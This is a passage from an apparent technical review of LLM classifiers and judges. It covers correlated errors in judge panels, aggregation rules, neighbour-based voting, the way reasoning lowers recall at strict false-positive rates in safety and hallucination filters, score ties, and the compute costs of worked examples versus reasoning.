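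Different wording, reversed label order and a temperature of 0.5 hardly changed the effective number of votes on MNLI. A chain of thought raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing models from different developers also helped little. The two pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, but the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

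Errors correlate partly because some items are harder than others, so nine models can have an effective number near two without being as alike as nine samples from one model. Item difficulty is also why even a single model's attempts had a correlation of 0.40 in Bay and Yearick's log. Likewise, 16 votes from one model and prompt in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* amounted to 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes.

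The gap between the actual and independent votes is ambiguous in the same way. Kohli's simulation accounted for difficulty, but with only three levels based on human disagreement. With ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the MNLI gap, up from 6.8%. A measure of what is difficult for models might explain more.

The binomial formula also overestimates the benefit of adding votes when it uses average accuracy. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found this with groups of 11 judges based on Llama-3.3-70B or GPT-4. On most inputs, nearly all the votes were right or nearly all were wrong. Adding votes barely changed the error rate, although the formula predicted a steady fall.

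### Is the best judge a fair comparison?

Kohli concludes that the best single judge matches or beats the panel, but chose that judge using the same items on which it was scored. That choice can't explain a 6.5-point lead on SNLI, which is 65 items. However, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and a developer without labelled data would not have known which to use.

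A judge's accuracy on one task can also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three datasets. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

Without labels, the relevant comparison is with an average judge, and the panel beats it. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, calculated from their error rates, so the vote added 4.5 points. The choice of comparison helps explain why earlier work was more favourable to panels. Verga and colleagues, who proposed panels of smaller models in 2024, compared them with the average individual judge, according to Kohli.

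The correct labels are uncertain too. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most, and this third included 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer for those 51 items. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that only a minority of annotators chose.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain why the panel had so few effective votes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, it still had only 2.7. Kohli also tested pairwise judging on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a poll of annotators. The panel had 2.0 effective votes there and scored 92.7%, while the best judge scored 95.5%.

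If the aim is to reproduce the spread of human opinion, accuracy against a single label is the wrong measure. Li, Yu and Li compared the vote shares of their 32 judges with the shares of annotators who chose each label. The panel matched the annotators' shares about as closely as two to four randomly drawn human labels per item would.

### Why better aggregation rules recovered little

If some judges are better than others, giving them more weight might help. Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority:

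| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' patterns of agreement, without using any correct labels. When most judges share a mistake, the method tends to treat the mistake as the truth and the dissenting judge as unreliable.

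Weighting votes by accuracy could change very few results. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the five weakest judges together outweighed the four strongest. Such weights can change the result only when labels tie, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items. The third rule gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with others', but its results were unstable, and it lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

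Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed nearly half of the gap on SNLI and a third of it on AlphaNLI, so Kohli's argument that no weighting scheme can get around the correlation is too strong. This weighting would need labelled data, but so did two of the three rules. No weighting can recover a label that no judge chose, which limits any rule to 94.9% on MNLI.

### Larger panels and newer models

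The 32 judges in Li, Yu and Li's study included 2026 models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They still provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Smaller panels did better than the full one on all three datasets:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 66.0 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| Best judge | 72.0 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| All 32 judges | 68.6 | 86.5 | 93.0 |
| Five most accurate judges | 73.3 | 86.9 | 93.8 |
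| The same five after up to two swaps | 74.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 |

The last row comes from replacing one or two of the top five judges with whichever others raised the panel's accuracy most. The replacements ranked between 12th and 32nd in individual accuracy. On SNLI, adding the least accurate judge improved the panel, which suggests that making different errors can help a panel more than individual accuracy does. But Li, Yu and Li chose each panel from 3,645 candidate panels using the same items they scored it on, so part of the gain is probably luck.

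Panels chosen without such a search rarely beat their best member. Kim formed every possible trio from 30 models on MMLU-Pro and from 22 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro and 5% on TruthfulQA, and on average it was 3.7 and 2.7 points less accurate than that member. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. The test put voting at a disadvantage, because many trios combined strong and weak models and a three-way split counted as an error.

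*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by just 0.06 points.

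Mixing models from different developers may still help. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared panels on 243 judgments of AI agents' behaviour. The two most accurate three-judge panels each used models from three developers, and panels with two models from one developer ranked lower.

None of these results compares a varied panel with repeated votes from one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, did so by generating 12 answers to each question with Qwen3-235B, then choosing among them either by self-consistency or by taking the answer favoured by four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), each of which solved the question once. Accuracy changed as follows:

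| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 65.4 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 33.3 | 35.9 |

The varied panel was more accurate on every benchmark, but the gain on GPQA Diamond was not statistically significant. Some of the advantage could come from the other models being better than Qwen3-235B, although Liu reports that a varied panel was also more accurate when its members were no better than the single model. The smaller gains on multiple-choice questions make sense because there are fewer wrong answers for the votes to split between. All four models agreed on the same wrong answer for 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 0.4% on MATH-500.

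### Votes from similar inputs

A classifier can also get varied votes by labelling other texts. Zou and colleagues call their method TestNUC. It needs a collection of unlabelled texts from the same source, such as old messages from a bank's customers, and it works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each new input, the system finds the *K* most similar texts, counting the input itself.
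3. The language model labels each of these texts separately.
4. The labels are put to a vote in which closer texts count for more.

With similarity *w<sub>i</sub>* and predicted label *a<sub>i</sub>* for text *i*, the result is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = y)$$

Here is an invented case in which the model misreads a new message about a card that hasn't arrived:

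| Message | Similarity | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks and still nothing in the post (new) | 1.00 | lost card |
| My new card hasn't come yet | 0.80 | card arrival |
| When will my card get here? | 0.75 | card arrival |
| Did my card go missing in the post? | 0.70 | lost card |
| Still waiting for my card | 0.70 | card arrival |

"Card arrival" wins 2.25 to 1.70. Ten more samples for the new message alone might all have been "lost card". The neighbours help because they express the same intent in words that are easier for the model to classify.

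Zou and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts from each of eight datasets, with 10 to 150 labels. The datasets covered customer intents, discussion topics, request domains, event types and emotions. Average accuracy was:

| Model | One answer | Self-consistency, 10 votes | TestNUC, 10 texts | TestNUC, 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.3 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
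| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.9 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 |

With ten texts, TestNUC beat ten repeated votes in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain over self-consistency was largest on Banking77, at 5.7 points, and smallest on GoEmotions, at 1.6. Similar comments in GoEmotions often express different emotions. Zou and colleagues found that only about 30% of a comment's 20 nearest neighbours shared its label.

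The comparison probably favors TestNUC, because the prompt asked for a label and a confidence score but no reasoning. Without reasoning, repeated votes only approach the greedy answer, so self-consistency over reasoning paths might have done better. All four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

Most of the benefit came from including the neighbours' labels rather than from weighting or filtering them. For GPT-4o-mini with 50 texts, an unweighted vote averaged 67.0%. Weighting by similarity raised this to 67.6%, and also dropping labels in which the model expressed low confidence raised it to 68.7%. A collection of 500 to 1,000 texts was enough for a substantial gain, and improvements tapered off after about 8,000 to 10,000. The neighbours' labels don't depend on the new input, so a developer could compute them once and reuse them.

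Neighbours can't correct a mistake that the model makes on all of them, such as ignoring a company's rule about locked-out customers. They can also outvote a correct label. For example, the phone review's embedding might be closest to those of other reviews that mention a gorgeous screen and quick delivery, most of them from buyers who kept the phone.

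## What changes when the classifier must give a score or keep false alarms rare?

The operator of a safety filter usually has to keep false alarms rare, so the filter flags only the inputs with the highest scores. Its value then depends on how well it ranks those inputs, not on its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5. In the main study of this problem, reasoning before the label usually raised accuracy but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Taking only a few votes has a related weakness, because it produces too few distinct scores to set a strict threshold.

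### 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones

Suppose a chat service receives 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones a day. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its filter flags 1,000 harmless messages, so even if it catches 90 of the harmful ones, 92% of its alarms are false. At 1%, it flags only 100 harmless messages. Here are two versions of the filter, with invented results:

| | Direct answering | Reasoning first |
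|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.1% | 90.0% |
| False alarms at the default threshold | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages caught at the default threshold | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful messages caught at a 10% false-positive rate | 80 | 90 |
| Harmful messages caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 40 | 9 |

Reasoning halves the false alarms at the default threshold, which raises accuracy by ten points. But suppose it also gives all 1,090 flagged messages nearly the same score, close to 1. To get down to 100 false alarms, the operator has to drop nine tenths of the flagged messages almost at random, including nine tenths of the harmful ones. Direct answering produces more false alarms at the default threshold, but many of them score only 0.6 or 0.7, so a higher threshold removes them and keeps 40 harmful messages.

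Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on how many harmful messages score higher than 99% of the harmless ones.

### Safety and hallucination detection with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, measured this effect on two tasks. In safety detection, tested on nine datasets, the model decides whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply is unsafe. In hallucination detection, tested on six, the model decides whether an answer goes beyond the documents provided with it.

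The team tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models without any training on the tasks, plus three fine-tuned detectors. They switched off the reasoning models' reasoning by starting the output with an empty thinking block. The score was always the label probability, which they read after the reasoning when there was any. The table gives average percentages with reasoning off and then on:

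| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 / 77.7 | 31.8 / 29.5 | 67.2 / 73.1 | 29.0 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 / 81.8 | 36.1 / 24.1 | 81.7 / 83.8 | 51.0 / 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 / 80.6 | 31.7 / 8.1 | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 / 82.4 | 39.8 / 16.1 | 83.1 / 85.7 | 54.4 / 53.3 |
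| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.9 / 80.2 | 39.9 / 22.3 | 81.4 / 85.0 | 51.3 / 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned 8B detectors | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 |

The last row covers two models, a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety and Lynx-8B, a hallucination detector. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the study's 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered average recall at 1% in all 19.

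Reasoning lowered recall most in the fine-tuned safety classifier. Before fine-tuning, it lowered Llama-3-8B's recall by only 2.3 points at a 1% false-positive rate. Training on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning raised recall at that rate to 40.0% with reasoning off but lowered it to 13.8% with reasoning on. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall was still lower with reasoning on (46.0%) than off (62.6%). The gap closed at a lower false-positive rate in hallucination detection, where QwQ-32B's recall was about the same in both modes at 3%. At 15%, its recall was 84.8% with reasoning on and 77.4% with it off.

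Some of the accuracy gain from reasoning on safety tasks probably came from a badly placed default threshold. On OpenAI's moderation test set, reasoning raised the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%, but its ROC-AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, fell from 0.950 to 0.921. A higher threshold for direct answers might have raised accuracy as much. ROC-AUC was higher with reasoning off for seven of the nine safety models. For hallucination detection, it was higher with reasoning on in seven of ten cases, so reasoning seems to have improved the ranking overall while making it worse among the highest-scoring examples. The overall improvement is plausible because checking an answer against documents involves comparing details.

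Reasoning can also help at strict thresholds if it produces few false alarms at the default threshold. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination sets, QwQ-32B with reasoning flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at the default threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% for direct answering. The reported percentages imply that this set has about 500 faithful answers, so a 1% rate allows about five false alarms, and a few unusual answers can change the threshold substantially.

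### Why wrong answers look certain after reasoning

A chain of thought changes what a label probability measures. When the model answers directly, it is the probability of the label given the text, *P*(*a* | *x*). After reasoning, it is *P*(*a* | *r*, *x*), which also depends on one particular line of reasoning. If that reasoning ends with "so this message is unsafe", the next label will almost certainly be "unsafe", whether or not the reasoning was sound. The same effect appeared with Bahuguna's exam questions.

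Chegini and colleagues traced the change by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the label probability at that point. For one harmless message, Llama-3-8B's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily towards 1. Some rise was inevitable because the team chose inputs on which the reasoning had ended in the wrong label, so how close the probability came to 1 is more informative than the rise itself. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers had less extreme scores.

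The scores produced with reasoning on still carried some information. At the default threshold, the fine-tuned safety classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 13.8%, compared with the roughly 5% expected if it had ranked the flagged texts at random. On two of the nine test sets, however, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was zero, compared with 21.2% and 78.2% with reasoning off. One possible reason is that more than 1% of the harmless texts shared the highest score, so any threshold that flagged some texts would have exceeded the 1% limit.

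Training a model to reason doesn't always damage its label probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled for reasoning had better-calibrated label probabilities than the ordinary version, which flagged nearly everything. But calibration measures how closely the probabilities match how often the labels are right, and a well-calibrated model can still have poor recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

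### Combining the two modes

Chegini and colleagues first told the model to answer "unsafe" only if its certainty met a threshold, such as 90%. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, this raised recall with reasoning at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Answering directly, without reasoning, still did better overall.

Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better. These are the safety results for the five ordinary models, with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with the average of the two scores:

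| Model | Accuracy: off / on / average | Recall at 1%: off / on / average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 / 65.8 / 67.2 | 21.7 / 3.5 / 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 / 77.7 / 79.0 | 31.8 / 29.5 / 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 / 78.9 / 79.2 | 33.5 / 21.7 / 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 / 81.9 / 81.8 | 32.6 / 30.4 / 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 / 81.8 / 82.2 | 36.1 / 24.1 / 33.0 |

The team reports that the average consistently matches or beats the better mode. That slightly overstates the safety results, where direct answering alone had higher recall for two of the five models and the average never beat it by more than 1.3 points. The gain can be larger for hallucination detection. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, above either mode alone.

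Averaging helps because the direct score separates messages that reasoning scores almost equally. Suppose two messages both score 0.99 after reasoning, but direct answering gives them 0.90 and 0.30. Their averages are 0.945 and 0.645, so a strict threshold can keep the first and drop the second. Averaging requires one direct answer per message in addition to the reasoning.

### Confidence stated in words

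A model can also write down how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared that number with the label probability. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was:

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

With reasoning off, stated confidence had a recall of zero on five of the nine test sets, including XSTest, where the label probability caught 94.9% of the unsafe texts. Yet the two scores ranked texts similarly overall (rank correlation 0.86). Ties probably explain the difference in recall. If a model writes "95" or "100" for a large share of texts, no threshold can pick out the top 1%. Written scores can cluster in other tasks too. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models that graded mathematics solutions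 from 1 to 10 gave most of them scores near 10.

With reasoning on, the label probability had only a small lead over stated confidence, which did better on three of the nine sets. Label probabilities are therefore better mainly when the model answers directly. The prompt's wording also affects recall. When the prompt also asked for a confidence number, the label probability's recall after reasoning was 16.8%, about twice the 8.1% that QwQ-32B reached with the ordinary prompt.

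Label probabilities can tie too, if a developer sees only the most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, looks for the opposite label among the 20 most likely tokens. If that label is missing, the chosen label gets a score of exactly 1.0. This would presumably happen more often after reasoning, when the opposite label has almost no probability.

### The mean score and the most likely score

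Model judges that grade responses on a scale face the same loss of detail. Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The mean

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k} k\,p(k)$$

is 7.4 for one and 6.6 for the other, where *p*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument.

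*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the two scores using four judges from 2024. The test data were 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Across 120 comparisons of judges, prompts and datasets, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92. These are the RewardBench results when the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9:

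| Judge | No reasoning: most likely score | No reasoning: mean | Chain of thought: most likely score | Chain of thought: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Without reasoning, the mean had an average advantage of 7.4 points over the most likely score, and a chain of thought reduced this to 2.3. On MT-Bench, the advantage fell from about 7 points to about 2. It shrank because reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a RewardBench response averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When nearly all the probability is on one score, the mean and the most likely score are almost the same.

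Ties account for nearly all of the mean's advantage over the most likely score. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation explains about 6.7 of 7.1 points. A finer scale didn't prevent ties, as GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs when it could choose from 99 scores.

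Small judges needed chain-of-thought reasoning when they read both responses together and named the better one. With the mean, Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with a chain of thought and 33.4% without. GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench without a chain of thought, at 90.5% against 88.6%.

Keeping the probabilities until the last step also helps when a judge model is biased towards one position in a pair. The study tested each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a chain of thought and could then answer "better", "equal" or "worse". Taking its most likely verdict for each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%.

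### How strict can a vote be?

With ten votes, the strictest rule is to flag a message only if all ten are "harmful", so an operator who still gets too many false alarms can't tighten it further. Suppose that 200 of the service's 10,000 harmless messages mislead the model so badly that each reasoning path has a 98% chance of ending in "harmful". All ten paths will end in "harmful" for about 163 of them. That is a false-positive rate of 1.6%, so even the strictest rule can't meet the 1% limit.

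More votes allow a stricter threshold, but they don't necessarily separate harmful messages from harmless ones. With 100 votes, requiring at least 99 for "harmful" would leave about 81 of these false alarms, or 0.8%. But if 60 of the 100 harmful messages also have a 98% chance of a "harmful" vote, the number of those caught falls from 49 to 24. The threshold only looks more precise, because chance determines which of these messages reach 99 votes.

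### Does averaging over reasoning paths restore the score?

Instead of counting labels, a developer can average the label probability over *N* reasoning paths:

$$\hat{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid r_i, x)$$

Averaging the label's probability over sampled chains of reasoning estimates the model's total probability for that label across all possible chains. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used this method to check solutions to mathematics problems, averaging the probability of "Yes" over 32 chains. But if each chain gives a probability very close to 0 or 1, the average is almost the same as the vote share. The small remaining differences can break ties, but they may be a poor guide to which message is more likely to be harmful.

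No published test seems to have measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate with this kind of average. The closest evidence comes from search, where a model scores passages by their relevance to a query. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained Qwen2.5 models on about 386,000 examples, with or without reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They ranked passages by the probability of "true" and measured NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages come near the top of the first ten. The results for the 7B model were:

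| Score | MS MARCO (web search) | BRIGHT (harder queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| One reasoning path | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Average over eight paths | 59.2 | 30.7 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

With a single reasoning path, almost no scores on one of the web-search sets fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging over eight paths raised the share in that range to 20%. Averaging also recovered about a third of the ranking quality lost to reasoning on MS MARCO and nearly all of it on BRIGHT, but it never beat the model that answered without reasoning.

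In one example, the query asked how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mostly compared jammed fingers with broken ones. In its reasoning, the model rated the passage "somewhat relevant", but it then had to choose between "true" and "false". It chose "true" with a probability of 0.999, so the score didn't reflect the partial relevance. The average over eight reasoning paths was 0.877, while the model without reasoning gave 0.374.

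In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better training would solve the problem by using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning models' labels. Accuracy matched or exceeded direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons, but ranking was still 0.3 to 3.7 points worse in all nine. They also trained Qwen3-8B to write the same label twice, before and after its reasoning. On a web-search test, ranking by the probability of the first label gave 72.7, and ranking by the second gave 68.2. Since the two labels were identical, the difference came from the score. Without fine-tuning, however, reasoning sometimes helped, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B on BRIGHT.

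A related option is to have the model write a score several times and average the results. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) reports that model judges' estimates correlate more closely with human scores as the number of queries grows. For a safety filter, though, the difficult messages are the harmless ones that get high scores on nearly every reasoning path, so averaging leaves their scores close to 1.

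### Direct answers trained on reasoned probabilities

Another approach uses reasoning only during training. In *GLiDE* (2026), a teacher model reasons about each training question, and the developers record the probability it then gives each option. A student model learns to produce those probabilities directly, without seeing the reasoning. For example, from a target of 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.00 for four options, the student learns that the third is a plausible alternative and the fourth is not. If the teacher is already confident without reasoning, the student learns from the teacher's direct probabilities instead. A single chain of reasoning can still give an extreme target, but training on many similar questions should average out some of the extremes.

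Jev, another 2026 model, also returns a probability for each option without writing any text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) measured its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, on 33 datasets. Jev's error was 0.074, an open-weight Qwen model's was 0.075, and a small Gemma model's was 0.184. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna on all eight political science reading tasks when each question was asked once. Jev's calibration was not consistently different from that of Qwen3.8-27B. An ordinary open-weight model's label probabilities can therefore be about as well calibrated as those of a model built to produce them.

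## At equal cost, which use of extra compute raises accuracy most?

For a classifier with short inputs, worked examples are usually the cheapest way to raise accuracy, because the provider can process them once and reuse the work. Reasoning costs several times as much and helps mainly when the model has to check something step by step. A vote over ten reasoning paths can cost as much as a direct answer from a larger model priced 40 times higher, and the larger model may well be the better use of the money.

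### A worked budget

Suppose that each text, with its instructions, takes 300 tokens and the label takes 5. The developer can add 20 examples of 60 tokens each, or have the model write 300 tokens of reasoning. An output token costs as much as five input tokens. A cached token, which the provider has already processed for an earlier request, costs a tenth of a new one. Here is the cost per text, counted in input tokens:

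| Method | Calculation | Cost | Relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 300 + 5 × 5 | 325 | 1.0 |
| 20 examples, cached | 300 + 120 + 25 | 445 | 1.4 |
| 20 examples, not cached | 300 + 1,200 + 25 | 1,525 | 4.7 |
| One reasoning path | 300 + 5 × 305 | 1,825 | 5.6 |
| Ten votes, sharing one input | 300 + 10 × 1,525 | 15,550 | 47.8 |
| Ten votes, paying for the input each time | 10 × 1,825 | 18,250 | 56.2 |

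Twenty cached examples cost as much as 24 tokens of reasoning, or about one sentence. Sharing the input saves only 15% of the cost of ten votes, because output accounts for most of the cost. Even if adaptive stopping ended every vote after four samples, the cost would be 7,300, or 16 times that of cached examples.

Current prices are close to these assumptions. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, output costs five times as much as input for every Claude model. OpenAI uses the same ratio for its GPT-6 models, except on long prompts, where it is 3.75. Google charges five times as much for output as for input on a Flash model and six times as much on a Pro preview model. At a ratio of six to one, a reasoning path would cost 6.5 times as much as a direct answer, rather than 5.6 times.

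Cached input costs a tenth of the normal price at OpenAI and Google and on most Claude models. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 it costs a twentieth, so prompting with the 20 examples costs 1.2 times as much as direct answering.

Caching saves money only when traffic is steady, though. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes. If texts arrive so rarely that every request has to store the examples again, each request costs 300 + 1,500 + 25, or 1,825, the same as a reasoning path. Examples retrieved for each text can't be cached, but a request with five of them would cost only 625.

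The least certain assumption is the length of the reasoning. The thinking modes that Madur measured averaged between 33 and 2,639 tokens, which would put the cost of one path between 490 and 13,520.

### A study that favours reasoning over examples

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as pairwise judges on the four parts of RewardBench, and showed every pair in both orders. They compared thinking mode with several additions to the non-thinking judge:

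- three, five or seven worked examples;
- a written rubric;
- a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet;
- three judgments combined into one.

These are the results for the 4B model, with compute relative to the plain non-thinking judge:

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three judgments combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
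| Three examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking added more than twice as much accuracy as seven examples and used less than a quarter of the compute. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Thinking raised the 1.7B model's average accuracy from 67.6% to 77.9%, while seven examples raised it to 71.8%. For the 0.6B model, thinking raised the average from 51.9% to 62.0%, and seven examples raised it to 56.4%. Combining three judgments added less than two points at every size.

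The compute figures are theoretical counts of arithmetic operations, which treat an input token and an output token as about equally expensive. They also assume that the model processes the examples afresh for every pair. Prices are different on both counts. The study reports input and output separately, so we can estimate what the same tokens would cost with output at five times the price of input and repeated text at a tenth:

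| Method | Reported compute | Estimated price, no caching | Estimated price, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Seven examples | 8.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Three judgments combined | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Thinking | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With caching, seven examples cost half as much as thinking. Thinking raises accuracy more in total, but the examples raise it more per extra dollar. The reference answer looks cheap only because its compute figure excludes the compute a much larger model used to write it.

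The non-thinking judge was probably doing some reasoning too. Its output took a quarter as much compute as its input, which included two complete chatbot responses. A verdict alone would take only a few tokens, so the judge must usually have written some explanation. By the same price estimate, a thinking judge would cost about seven times as much as one that wrote only the verdict, compared with three times as much as this non-thinking judge.

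### Why judging and sentiment give different answers

About 90% of the 4B model's gain from thinking came from two parts of the benchmark. Accuracy rose by 19 points on Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code, and by almost as much on Chat Hard, where the worse response may be eloquent but wrong, or may answer a slightly different question. In both, the judge has to check a response against a problem or a set of instructions, which classifying a film review rarely requires.

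The ordinary Chat pairs are more like sentiment analysis, in that the model is nearly always right without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy on these pairs by one point. The model chose correctly in both modes on 93.4% of them, and was right with thinking but wrong without it on only 2.7%.

The right answer on Safety depends on a policy about what a chatbot should refuse, much as sentiment labels depend on the annotators' conventions. Seven examples gave higher accuracy than thinking on this part at all three model sizes, by 9.9, 8.1 and 4.0 points from smallest to largest. Formatting can't explain the 4B result, because that model gave an unusable verdict on only 0.1% of the Safety pairs even without examples. The judge study's Safety results agree with the sentiment results, where examples also added more than thinking on five-grade product reviews.

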